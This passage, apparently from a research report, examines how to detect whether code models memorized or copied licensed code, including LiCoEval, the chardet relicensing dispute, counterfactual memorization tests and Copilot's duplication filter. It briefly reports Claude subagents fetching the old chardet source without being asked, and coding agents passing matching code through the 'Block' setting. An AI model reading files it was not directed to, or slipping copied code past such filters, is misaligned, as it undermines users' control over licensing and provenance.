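The number of outputs flagged as suspicious also depends on whether the score uses mean or maximum similarity. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) compared methods that ChatGPT wrote with existing code under copyleft licences such as the GPL. At a cut-off of 0.70, switching from mean to maximum similarity more than doubled the number of suspicious methods, from 102 (1.48%) to 232 (3.35%).

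A score also doesn't measure how likely the match is to occur by chance. Suppose a programmer without access to the source would write each token the same way with probability r. A run of n tokens then matches by chance with probability r^n. For twenty tokens of routine code with r at 0.9, that is 12%. With r at 0.5, it is about one in a million. Extra length is therefore much stronger evidence of copying where each token involves a real choice than in code that everybody writes alike.

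The Quake constant, 0x5F3759DF, is a good example of rarity. It shares its first five digits with 0x5F375A86, the value Lomont later found, presumably because the mathematics allows few alternatives for those digits. The last three digits are the evidence of copying, and if they were equally likely to take any value, the probability of a chance match would be about one in 4,000. A similarity measure counts the whole constant as one token, and JPlag ignores its value.

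### LiCoEval's attempt to rule out independent creation

In US copyright law, a "striking similarity" between two works can establish copying without proof that the defendant had access to the original, if the similarity rules out independent creation. In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to turn this idea into a numerical test for code models, whose training data is mostly secret.

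The researchers used WizardCoder, a 15-billion-parameter code model with public training data. They took 10,000 Python functions from that data and another 10,000 from projects under restrictive licences, which the developers of the training set had tried to exclude. From the second group, they also dropped any candidate that resembled a function in the training data, even loosely. For each function, the model received everything above the body (the comments at the top of the file, the imports, the signature and the description) and wrote the body by greedy decoding. The score was the highest of three measures of similarity between the generated and original text (BLEU, edit similarity and the overlap between their sets of short token runs).

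Functions from the training data generally scored higher, but some unseen functions also scored very high, occasionally a perfect 1. Text similarity alone therefore could not rule out independent creation. Xu and colleagues added conditions until only training functions passed. The original function's body must have more than ten lines and a cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the function) above three. The text similarity must exceed 0.6, and the output must contain at least one comment identical to one in the original. In the first experiment, 24 functions from the training data met these conditions and no unseen function did.

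Because they had chosen the conditions after looking at those results, they repeated the test on 20,000 other functions with WizardCoder and a second model, Poro. The test flagged 31 outputs from WizardCoder and two from Poro, all for functions in the training data. Five developers and three lawyers reviewed the 33 pairs without knowing their origin. On average, a reviewer thought independent creation could be ruled out for 32 of them.

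These are the best published error rates for a similarity standard of this kind. Zero cases in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 10,000, so for WizardCoder in the second test, a flag is at least ten times as likely for a function in the training data as for an unseen one. The false positive rate on ordinary code could be higher, because the researchers removed every function that resembled something in the training data from the unseen group, and this also removed the common code that programmers are most likely to write alike. The models were also much weaker than current ones, and a stronger model may write more close matches without having seen the original. Requiring an identical comment makes coincidental matches less likely, because prose leaves more room for choice than code does, but it also misses cases where a model reproduces the code and drops the comments.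 Xu and colleagues accept that their standard probably misses many real cases.

They then applied the standard to 14 models and 4,187 widely copied functions whose files stated a licence. The share of strikingly similar outputs ranged from zero to 2.17%. It was 2.01% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.12% for GPT-4o and 0.88% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. When asked for the licence of the code they had just reproduced, GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was never right. For copyleft code, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave any correct answers, in two of five cases. A programmer with a suspicious suggestion has to find the source that a benchmark like this supplies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a retrieval system that returns the 100 most similar snippets from a model's training set with their authors, though someone still has to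 judge whether any of them is close enough to count.

### The chardet rewrite

In March 2026, Dan Blanchard, who maintains the Python library chardet, used a similarity score as evidence that no copying had taken place. Chardet guesses which character encoding a text uses and has more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a copyleft licence. Blanchard has maintained it since 2012 and had long wanted to change the licence, which kept chardet out of Python's standard library. On 2 March, the project released version 7.0.0, which Blanchard had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. Chardet's *Changelog* (2026) called it a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite". Three weeks later, chardet moved all 7.x releases to 0BSD, which does not require attribution.

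Two days after the release, Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to relicense the project. Pilgrim wrote that they had had "ample exposure" to the original code, so this was not a clean-room rewrite, in which one team describes a program and another, which has never read its source, writes a new one. Blanchard conceded that there had been no such separation but called it "a means to an end, not the end itself", the end being code that did not derive from the original. As proof that the new code met this standard, Blanchard offered JPlag scores. The new version had a maximum similarity of 1.29% with the previous release, while earlier releases had mostly scored between 80% and 93% against one another. In *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, Willison (2026) quotes both sides and finds their arguments credible, but leans towards Blanchard's.

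Blanchard's longer defence, *chardet rewrite controversy*, lists all three matches that JPlag found, which total 47 tokens. One pairs two import blocks that import different things, another is the usual code for reading command-line options, and the last pairs a list of language codes with unrelated initial settings. Blanchard also describes a change of design from many detectors running in parallel to a single twelve-stage pipeline.

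In the same table, versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 have an average similarity of only 3.30%, but a maximum of 80.05%. Version 6.0.0 kept the old detection code and added a large amount of new material, which diluted the average. A low average can therefore mislead, since Blanchard does not dispute that 6.0.0 derives from the original. For 7.0.0 both figures are low, so dilution cannot explain them.

Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, objects that a model can easily rewrite code in another style, and that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score low even though most people would agree that it derived from the original. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, saw no basis for concluding that chardet 7.0.0 must stay under the LGPL, because nobody had identified any protected expression that survived in it. Pilgrim's complaint is about how the new code was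 made, while the JPlag score and Fontana's argument are about what it contains. Even on Blanchard's terms, the score is incomplete, because a program's protected structure can survive when its text is rewritten, and courts set aside unprotected elements before they compare programs.

To test what a low score can prove, Moumoula and colleagues had three coding agents each rewrite six copyleft Python projects from scratch three times, with the original files open in the workspace. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag and six below 5%. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 scored no higher than that against their own original. A score of 1.29% would therefore be expected from independent code, and also from some rewrites by an agent that had the source open.

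The scores also varied widely between runs with the same prompt. Claude's three rewrites of Algo, a tool for setting up private networks, scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. For every combination of agent and project, at least one of the three runs scored below 25%. Anyone who wants a low score can run the agent a few times and publish the lowest result. High scores are still informative, because unrelated code did not produce them.

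This means that Blanchard's score is not enough on its own to support the argument. The experiment does not show that chardet 7 is a copy, because the agents worked from the original, which Blanchard had told Claude to avoid.

Moumoula and colleagues also looked for details that survive a rewrite, such as imported libraries, distinctive strings and configuration values. The rewrites kept 48% of these details from their originals, while unrelated projects contained only 13% of them. However, one of the researchers had also written a fresh program for each task from a specification, and on a similar set of details these programs matched the originals slightly more often than the rewrites did (50% against 44%). For example, a face-swapping tool needs the same image libraries whoever writes it. The comparison is rough because there was only one such program for each project, and its author extended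 all six after seeing early results. Still, it suggests that a rare detail is evidence of origin only if it is also rare among programs that do the same job.

In the experiment, only the session records revealed that an agent had the original. For chardet, Blanchard first said that the work began in an empty repository with no access to the old source, but the transcripts he later published show that Claude read old files along the way, some at his request. Its subagents once fetched the 567-line main detector file without being told to, though the new detection engine was already complete by then, and Blanchard had written most of the old file. Such transcripts can show which files an agent opened, but not what the model retained from training. When asked to describe chardet's design from memory, Claude got most of the architecture right, but it made mistakes in the details and invented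 names for internal states that have none in the source.

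## Would the model have written the same code anyway

When Claude described chardet's design from memory, it may have drawn on the source code, the documentation or years of discussion about the library, and the description alone cannot show which. Similarly, when a model's code closely matches a particular function, the model may have learned to write it from that function or from the rest of its training data. The output is the same in both cases, so no similarity score can distinguish them. The direct test is to train a second model on the same data without the function, give it the same prompt and see whether it writes the same code.

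### Leaving one example out

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this idea into a definition for classifiers, models that attach a label to an input, such as the word "bird" to a photograph. Suppose a training procedure A runs on a dataset S. The memorization score of example i, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

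where h is the trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without that example. Both terms are probabilities because training involves random choices. A score near 1 means that the model gets the label right only if it trained on the example. A score near 0 means that the example made no difference.

Feldman's explanation for why accurate models memorize is that real data contain many rare types, and a training set often has only one example of each. A training procedure cannot distinguish, from one example, a rare type that will appear again from an outlier that won't, so memorizing both gives the best accuracy. In one of Feldman's numerical illustrations, about 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their type, and a learner that fails to fit them is about 7% less accurate than the best possible learner. If the argument applies to code as well as labels, models should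 memorize unusual functions most, and developers cannot prevent this without making the models worse.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the score to text. In place of a right or wrong label they used M, the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)].$$

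Zhang and colleagues define counterfactual memorization of a document as the average accuracy on that document of models trained on it, minus the average accuracy of models that were not. To estimate it, they took about two million documents from each of three text collections and trained 400 small models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents, so roughly 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. They averaged over many models because two models trained on the same data already differ by chance, and they judged a single pair too noisy to reveal the effect of one document.

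The scores are higher for rare text than for routine text. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-market notice that a website generates from a template, changing only the company names and prices, scored below 0.04, because a model that has seen the other notices can predict this one.

For code, Pappu and colleagues use the yes-or-no version already described, in which an example is memorized if the model reproduces it and a control model does not. Strictly, each example needs its own control model, but that would cost too much, so they used a single control that had trained on none of the test examples. Their main test examples were synthetic programs for cryptographic tasks. A model that trained on thousands of them may complete one because it learned a common style from the others, and this could still count as memorization because the control trained on none of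 them.

### Matches that survive removal

Pappu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that ends in `range(10`. A model that correctly continues it with a closing parenthesis has matched the training example, but any competent programmer would do so too. The same is true on a larger scale of boilerplate (code that nearly every program of a certain kind must include) and idioms (customary ways of writing common steps).

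A model can also reproduce a longer passage after its apparent source is removed from the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and collected the training passages for which each model, given 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. When they deleted only exact occurrences of those passages and retrained, the new model still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted text that shared shorter runs of tokens with a passage, it completed about 1%. The passages that could still be completed had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, shared fragments with other documents, or followed a predictable pattern such as counting.

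Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which completed 74.4% of the passages without having seen them verbatim. Both experiments used general text. Code is at least as repetitive, so there is no reason to expect lower figures for code.

A developer might retrain without an author's file and show that the new model still writes the function. This would not establish that the original model did not need the file if near-copies of it remained in the data. Liu and colleagues also showed that a developer could produce such a result on purpose. They built training sets that contained no long run of tokens from a chosen passage, and a model fine-tuned on such a set still completed the passage verbatim. A developer's statement that a file is not in its training data can therefore be true under an exact-match definition and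 still mislead.

An author can run into the opposite problem if the test removes too little. Among documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found that scores fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39), because removing one copy leaves the others in place. If the test left out only one of the many copies of the Quake square root function, the function would score near zero even though models memorize it. A test meant to show dependence on the author's work has to remove every copy and close variant of it. The result then shows that the model needed some copy of the work, but not which one.

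### An earlier checkpoint as the reference model

Since retraining is so expensive, researchers look for an existing reference model. Meeus and colleagues used four open models whose makers had also published a version saved before the last stage of training: OLMo-3 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, StarCoder-15B and CrystalCoder-7B. The earlier version served as the reference. The finished model, which they call the target, had trained further on a known collection of code. They tested OLMo-3 in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go, and the other two models in Python only.

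They took functions of 10 to 50 lines from each collection and had a small language model pick out those whose logic an owner would want to keep confidential, such as pricing rules. Between 7% and 10% of the functions passed, of which they kept up to 5,000 per collection. Each model received up to 250 tokens of the preceding code and the function's signature, the line that gives its name and inputs, but not the description of what the function does. It then wrote the rest by greedy decoding.

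The near-verbatim rates quoted earlier, 1.6% for the model and 1.2% for its earlier checkpoint (the reference), come from OLMo-3-32B on Python functions from a collection called CraneCode. Only 0.5% of the functions were counterfactual matches, meaning that the model matched and the reference did not. Out of 5,000 functions, the model matched about 80, of which 25 depended on the further training, so more than two thirds of the matches would have appeared without it. On the other collections the reference matched more often, up to 4.3% of functions in Rust, and counterfactual matches stayed between 0.3% and 1.0% of functions for every model and language.

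The other 55 matches could still come from memorization, because the reference model may have seen the code too. CraneCode consists of Python that its makers filtered and rewrote, and the originals may have been in the earlier training data. The functions in the OLMo-3 tests in other languages came from Stack-Edu, which was also used in pretraining. StarCoder's last stage was further training on the Python part of a collection it had already trained on, so its reference model had certainly seen the files. In these cases the comparison measures the effect of seeing code again. The 25 functions are good evidence that the last stage of training mattered, but the 55 could be boilerplate that any model would write or code that both versions had memorized earlier.

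### The same behaviour in different words

A model can reproduce a function's behavior with different text. Meeus and colleagues count a function as functionally memorized if the target model's version behaves like the original but its text scores below the usual BLEU threshold of 0.75, and the reference model's version does not behave like the original.

An AI coding agent (Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7) tested each function separately to compare behaviour. The agent devised ten inputs and built whatever the function needed to run, including stand-ins for databases and web services. It then ran the original and both models' versions, and recorded everything a caller could observe, such as returned values, errors and files written. Two functions counted as equivalent if they agreed on at least 80% of the inputs. The agents reached a verdict for about 90% of the functions, except in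 Rust, where they did so for about 80%. A simpler procedure, in which a model wrote the inputs and supporting code without an agent's repeated attempts, reached a verdict for 12.8%.

By this test, the models had functionally memorized between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions. OLMo-3-32B had the highest rates, with 3.4% in C and Rust and 1.7% in Java and Go. StarCoder and CrystalCoder had the lowest, at 0.3% to 0.5%, possibly because they write working code less often.

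In the clearest published case, the prompt was only the signature of a function that calculates a commission from a city and a sales volume. OLMo-3-32B wrote a table of rates for Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv that followed the original's, with the same sales thresholds, but arranged the code differently. The reference model instead wrote flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. Nothing in the signature suggests Bulgaria, so the three cities must have come from the further training. Even here, the exact source is uncertain, because the same collection contains at least three other functions with very similar logic.

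A text comparison misses most functional matches, and most textual matches fail the behaviour test, as the earlier comparison with BLEU showed. An output that fails the behaviour test may still have been copied. For example, OLMo-3-32B reproduced a function that fetches ratings from the book site Goodreads almost word for word (BLEU 0.88), but wrote a variable name where the original had a literal access key. The request therefore differed on every input, and the behaviour score was zero.

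A behavioural match can also be weaker evidence of copying than it appears. The functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced only in behaviour had, on average, 83 counterparts with similar meaning but different text in the Python training collection, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Logic that dozens of people have written is unlikely to be one owner's secret. The published Rust example hashes a key combined with a number and, if the result begins with five zeros, returns two of its characters. It appears to be part of a solution to a puzzle from Advent of Code, an annual set of programming puzzles, although the selecting model had instructions to exclude such solutions. Everyone who solves that puzzle has to write the same check, so the match shows that the model had learned the puzzle but not that it copied one person's solution.

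### How often an automated judge is right

An agent takes two to five minutes per function, too slow for a large codebase, so Meeus and colleagues checked cheaper methods against the agents' verdicts. They used 4,510 CraneCode functions, and for 89 of them (1.97%) OLMo-3-32B's version behaved like the original. The best method was the language-model judge mentioned earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how far two functions encode the same logic, with 68% true positives at 1% false positives. The share of its flags that are right, known as precision, is

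$$\frac{0.0197\times 0.68}{0.0197\times 0.68+0.9803\times 0.01}\approx 58\%.$$

The table gives the same calculation in numbers of functions, along with three others from their published rates.

| Method and setting | Equivalent functions | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Python, 1% false positives | 89 | 61 | 44 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Python, 0.1% false positives | 89 | 44 | 4 | 91% |
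| BLEU, Python, 1% false positives | 89 | 26 | 44 | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, C, 1% false positives | 365 | 108 | 42 | 72% |

The stricter setting makes Claude's flags far more reliable but misses half of the real cases. Llama's judgments on C caught only 30% of the equivalent functions, yet its flags were right more often than Claude's on Python at the same false positive rate, because equivalent functions were four times as common in C. Precision measured on one collection therefore does not transfer to another. Meeus and colleagues could also use the agents' verdicts to choose each setting. An accuser who runs the same judge on a private codebase has no such verdicts and cannot know the false positive rate there.

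These flags indicate only equivalence. In this collection, OLMo-3-32B functionally memorized about 1.0% of functions, roughly half of the 1.97% that were equivalent. If Claude catches memorized and non-memorized equivalents equally well, only about three in ten of the functions it flags at the 1% setting are functionally memorized.

### Where the checkpoint comparison is weak

Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural equivalence is a matter of degree, and that a version that copies half of a function's branches fails the test even though it may still leak something. They also note that a small bug or a difference in formatting can hide copied logic, and that the agents are not fully consistent. When they repeated the Python scoring with other agents, the scores correlated at between 0.74 and 0.79.

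A more serious problem is that the target model trained on much more than the functions under test, and some of that extra data may have made it a better programmer. The researchers tried to limit this effect by withholding descriptions and choosing functions with distinctive logic, but the Rust example suggests that it still occurs. The reference model wrote the same check for five leading zeros. However, it called an outdated version of the hashing library, added an unnecessary filter and returned the wrong pair of values. Its code failed every test, so the function counts as memorized. A model that had only learned the current library and read the signature more carefully might have passed.

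The figures for C give a rough idea of how much chance contributes. The target wrote equivalent code for 8.1% of the functions and the reference for 6.3%, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. But the target had functionally memorized 3.4% of the functions, and the reference failed on all of these. There must therefore be other functions, at least 1.6% of the total, on which the reference succeeded and the target failed. Memorization is unlikely to explain those failures. More probably, two versions of a model make somewhat different mistakes, and the target succeeded on some of the 3.4% by chance. If chance helped both versions equally, exposure and improved skill together account for about 1.8% of the functions.

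Zhang and colleagues averaged over hundreds of models to remove this kind of noise. One pair of checkpoints can support an estimate for thousands of functions, but it provides much weaker evidence about any single function. The exceptions are outputs like the Bulgarian commission table, whose content rules out chance.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Someone without a reference model can still test for memorization by changing the prompt. *Learned or Memorized?* (April 2026) is based on the idea that a model that has memorized a solution depends on the familiar wording of the problem, so a small change to the prompt should make its performance collapse. A model that has learned the underlying method should get worse only gradually.

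The researchers tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. For tasks that start from a description, another model paraphrased the prompt at five increasing distances from the original. For tasks that start from code, they replaced more and more of the variable names with random ones. At each level they collected three answers per prompt and averaged the model's performance. If $m_j$ is the average at level j, then the sensitivity of the model on that task is the largest drop between neighbouring levels:

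$$\text{sensitivity}=\max_j\,(m_j-m_{j+1}).$$

The study calls the advantage a model gains from familiar inputs its "memorization advantage" and uses sensitivity to measure it. Most models scored below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks, but StarCoder2 scored about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems. The researchers suspected memorization, with good reason, since StarCoder2's documented training data include APPS. The same data also include CodeContests, another of the 19 benchmarks, but StarCoder2 showed no comparable spike there, so the test found only one of the two benchmarks known to be in the training data.

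Low scores are also ambiguous. All the models scored below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a public collection of security patches, and between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, though many researchers suspect that both have leaked into training data. The study interprets the low scores as a sign of real generalization, but acknowledges that heavy duplication could also produce them. A model that has seen a passage hundreds of times in slightly different settings may recall it from almost any prompt. The Quake function fits this description. StarCoder2's instruction-following version produced its constant when Hanmongkolchai asked only for a fast inverse square root, so rewording the request would probably not have removed the constant.

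The researchers acknowledge that a high score may mean either that the model memorized the original problem or that it lacks the knowledge to solve the altered one. They write that the method "cannot definitively prove memorization versus generalization in all cases", partly because they don't know most of the models' training data. Chen and colleagues disguised software projects and saw success rates fall. Their experiment was better at separating these explanations because they applied the same disguise to tasks newer than the models. Without such a control, a drop in performance may only mean that the altered problem is harder.

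The method's advantage is that it needs only a model that answers prompts, so an outsider can apply it to a commercial assistant whose weights and training data are not public. It can raise suspicion about a benchmark. But the study gives no error rate for judging a single author's function, because it compares score distributions over whole benchmarks and doesn't test individual items whose training status is known.

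### Why nobody retrains a deployed model

Only the developer can run the ideal experiment on a commercial code model, because it requires the full training data, the exact recipe and the computing power for another training run, which the developer usually doesn't share. A rival's model or an older release, which an outsider might use as the reference instead, differs from the model in question in far more than one file. StarCoder2 and Comma, for instance, differ in programming skill as well as in training data.

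Retraining is prohibitively expensive even for the developer. The 400 models that Zhang and colleagues trained for each collection had about 112 million parameters each, less than a hundredth of the size of the larger code models in this section. The same 400 models gave a score for every document, but nobody is going to train hundreds of copies of a large assistant. Retraining a single copy costs as much as the original run, and a comparison between one pair of models is still noisy. The developer would also have to decide what to remove, and Liu and colleagues' results of 40% and 1% show how much depends on that decision.

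Bordt and Pawelczyk cut the cost of research by running ten experiments inside one training run of 210 billion tokens. They altered 1.8% of the data and replicated earlier findings, including some on memorization, with little effect on the model's overall performance. Their models had up to 2.7 billion parameters. A developer could use the same approach in a run it was already planning, for example by withholding a random sample of repositories and later checking how often the model writes their code. That would give a false positive rate for the developer's own model. It would not settle a complaint about a file that the model did train on, because the experimenter must choose what to withhold before training begins.

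Another option, which takes less compute, is to return to a saved checkpoint and continue training twice, once with the disputed code and once without it. The checkpoint must predate every copy of the code, and for popular code that may mean going back almost to the start. In one experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk added a hidden statistical mark to some of the training data and found that marks added late in training were easier to detect than early ones. Adding the disputed file to the training data of a nearly finished model would therefore tend to exaggerate its effect, compared with a run in which the file appeared early and billions of other tokens followed. Influence functions, a technique borrowed from statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example without a second training run.

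## Duplication filters and code search indexes

Coding assistants must deliver suggestions almost instantly, which leaves no time to train a second model or estimate the influence of a training file. The companies that run them instead use duplication filters, which look up the suggested text in an index of existing code and either block a match or label it with links and licences. Researchers have built related search tools for models whose training data is public. All of these tools can find a file that contains the same code, but they cannot establish whether the model learned the code from that file.

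### How Copilot's filter works

The filter compares each Copilot suggestion, along with the code around it, with an index of public code. GitHub describes the compared text as about 150 characters long. *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot*, Salva's guide for business customers, gives a more exact threshold of 65 matching lexemes, which are the names, numbers, operators and punctuation marks that make up a program. GitHub counted about ten lexemes per line in 2021, so 65 lexemes is six or seven lines. The price-summing function used earlier to compare similarity measures has only 47 lexemes, so an exact copy of it would pass the filter unless enough of the surrounding code matched too.

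The filter strips out all spaces, tabs and line breaks before the comparison, as Salva explains in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, so a copy with different indentation still matches. Neither guide mentions any treatment of names like the one that makes JPlag immune to renamed variables. GitHub says the filter also hides a "near match" but doesn't define how near a match must be.

GitHub allows 10 to 20 milliseconds to look up a suggestion among billions of indexed files. If there is a match, Copilot's response depends on a setting. On "Block", it discards the suggestion and moves to the next one in its queue. On "Allow", it shows the suggestion and lists the files that contain the matching code, with links and any licence it detected.

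The index covers all public repositories on GitHub.com but no private repositories or code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, also offers the matching service to other developers through its cloud platform, Azure. Microsoft warns that the Azure index stops at 6 April 2023, so a developer who relies on it in late 2026 is missing more than three and a half years of code.

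### Chat, agents and Amazon's assistants

The filter began as a check on short completions in an editor. Programmers now also give whole tasks to agents, which write and edit files on their own, and the "Block" setting does not work for these agents. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced in February that the agent would highlight matches in its session logs even when the customer had chosen "Block". GitHub's *Application card* for its agents lists the same limitation for two other products. The table combines this information with the rest of GitHub's documentation.

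| Copilot product | Matching code on "Block" | References to matching code |
|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestions | hidden | on "Allow", for suggestions accepted without changes |
| Chat | hidden | on "Allow", with the response |
| Cloud agent (formerly coding agent) | can get through | in the session log |
| Command-line tool | can get through | not among the products GitHub lists |
| Spark, an app builder | can get through | none |

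A company may therefore have "Block" switched on for every employee and still receive matching code from an agent, so the setting alone is poor evidence that the code in its products went through a filter.

Amazon's assistants have similar reference trackers. In Amazon Q Developer, references are on by default in most editors. In the Visual Studio version, a log records where the programmer accepted a suggestion, the licence, the referenced source and the fragment in question, according to AWS's *Using code references*. When programmers use Q inside Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, Q omits any suggestion that has a reference. In Kiro, Amazon's newer assistant, references are off by default, and the log appears only when they are on, according to Kiro's *Code references*, updated in August 2026.

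Amazon's trackers may also search a different body of code. AWS described the tracker in CodeWhisperer, Q's predecessor, as detecting whether a suggestion resembles open-source training data. If it still works that way, a hit would show that the model had trained on similar code, while a hit in GitHub's index shows only that similar code was public when GitHub built the index. But Amazon's guides give no similarity threshold or match rate, so an outsider cannot judge how strong the evidence from a hit is.

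### Published match rates

GitHub has published several match rates but described its method only for the one from its 2021 trial. The trial covered 396 user weeks, meaning weeks in which one employee used Copilot for Python. About 0.1% of the suggestions overlapped with training code by sixty words or more. After removing repeats and routine code, GitHub counted one recitation for every ten user weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks.

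In August 2023, GitHub (2023) put the match rate at less than 1% of suggestions, citing its own previous research. Its current documentation repeats that figure, and Salva puts the rate at about 1%. None of these figures comes with a sample size, a list of languages or a date of measurement. Employees in the trial received about 1,150 suggestions per user per week, so a 0.1% rate would mean roughly one match per user each week, and a 1% rate more than eleven.

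These rates are also averages over very different situations. GitHub almost never saw a match when Copilot worked in an existing application, but saw them far more often in empty or nearly empty files, where the model has little code to adapt to. A student who starts a new exercise every day will get many more matches than the average suggests. The denominator also includes suggestions too short to reach the threshold, so the rate is lower than it would be for long suggestions alone.

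The figures count matches, and a match may be innocent, so none of them is an error rate. They also exclude copies the filter failed to recognize, and GitHub has published no estimate of how many there are.

### Searching a whole training set

If a model's training data is public, anyone can search it for the source of an output. BigCode, the research project behind StarCoder and StarCoder2, released its training data and a tool for searching it. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, each file in StarCoder2's dataset comes with its repository name, commit dates, detected licences and a permanent identifier from Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. A match therefore identifies a specific version of a file, and the file's history can be used to find the people who wrote it.

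Searching trillions of tokens quickly requires an index, and one good design is the suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. The line `x = x + 1` has five tokens and therefore five suffixes, which in alphabetical order (with symbols and digits before letters) are

```
+ 1
1
= x + 1
x + 1
x = x + 1
```

The suffixes that begin with `x` are now next to each other, so the size of that block gives the number of times `x` occurs. To find a longer phrase, a program looks at the middle of the sorted list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. For 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 steps. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that works this way, with indexes for text collections that total five trillion tokens. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, it counts a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average.

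*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to trace the answers of OLMo 2 32B and two related models to their full training data, about 3.2 billion documents. From each position in an answer, it finds the longest run of tokens that occurs verbatim in the data, then drops any run that lies inside another. It multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the smallest products, one for every twenty tokens of the answer. For each remaining run, it retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more, and ranks them by relevance. The search took about 4.5 seconds on average in a test on 98 conversations.

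Selecting runs by rarity led to more relevant documents than selecting them by length, which fits the earlier point about chance matches.

OLMoTrace suits prose better than code. Its matches can't continue past a full stop or a line break, so in code a match never covers more than one line. If a model copied a thirty-line function exactly, OLMoTrace could return only separate lines, many of which probably occur in thousands of other files. An investigator could instead search for the whole function in the infini-gram index, which has no such limit.

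A search of the complete training data can also show that a model did not train on a function's exact text, which GitHub's filter cannot do. The model may still have trained on near-copies. Outsiders cannot run this search for most commercial assistants because they do not have the training data.

### What a text search misses

A small edit can defeat a search for long runs of matching lexemes. Without its comments, the Quake square root function has about 80 lexemes, and its famous constant is near the middle, so every run of 65 lexemes includes it. If Copilot reproduced the function word for word except for Lomont's improved constant, no run of that length would match. Renaming one variable would have the same effect. Only GitHub's undefined rule about near matches could catch such copies.

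Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, showed that even a well-built filter can miss memorized text. They designed one that stopped a language model from ever reproducing a training passage word for word. The model still leaked training data in altered form when prompts asked for a change of style, and sometimes with the original prompts. They concluded that defining memorization as exact matching is too narrow. Their models are old now, but the argument applies to any exact-match filter because it concerns what the filter checks, not how good the model is.

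*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests how much renaming hurts the search for a piece of code's source. The test takes fragments from a collection of 100,000 snippets, replaces some recurring names with random strings, and tries to find the snippet each fragment came from. It compares OLMoTrace, MOSS-style fingerprints, and the paper's own hybrid, which picks 100 candidates with a neural network and then ranks them by their fingerprints. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all fragments of a value that is 1 if the true source ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on.

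| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace | Fingerprints | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 60 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 480 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At 60 tokens, close to Copilot's threshold, exact search does about half as well as the other methods. Each new name breaks the match into shorter pieces, which occur in many files. The gap may be slightly overstated, because OLMoTrace was scored on renamed fragments, while the other methods were scored on a mixture of renamed and unchanged ones. But the renaming was mild. Only names longer than three characters that occurred more than twice were eligible, and each had a one in five chance of being replaced.

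Even the hybrid's scores are probably better than an investigator could expect in a real dispute. The true source was always in the collection, the fragments were copied from it rather than generated by a model, and a real training set holds billions of snippets. The researchers also left out clones with changed statements, because a model may produce such code by generalizing from many sources, leaving no single original to find.

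GitHub's filter also misses code that is absent from its index. The index excludes private repositories, so the filter does not protect a company whose confidential code leaked into a training set. New code is missing until the next refresh. If an author takes down a public repository after a model has trained on it, the code will eventually disappear from the index, and the filter may then pass code that the model can still reproduce.

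When the filter is set to "Block", Copilot discards an exact copy and offers its next suggestion, which comes from the same model and may be the same code with one name changed. If an accused company used this setting, the absence of long exact matches in its code is therefore weak evidence that nothing was copied.

### What a match leaves open

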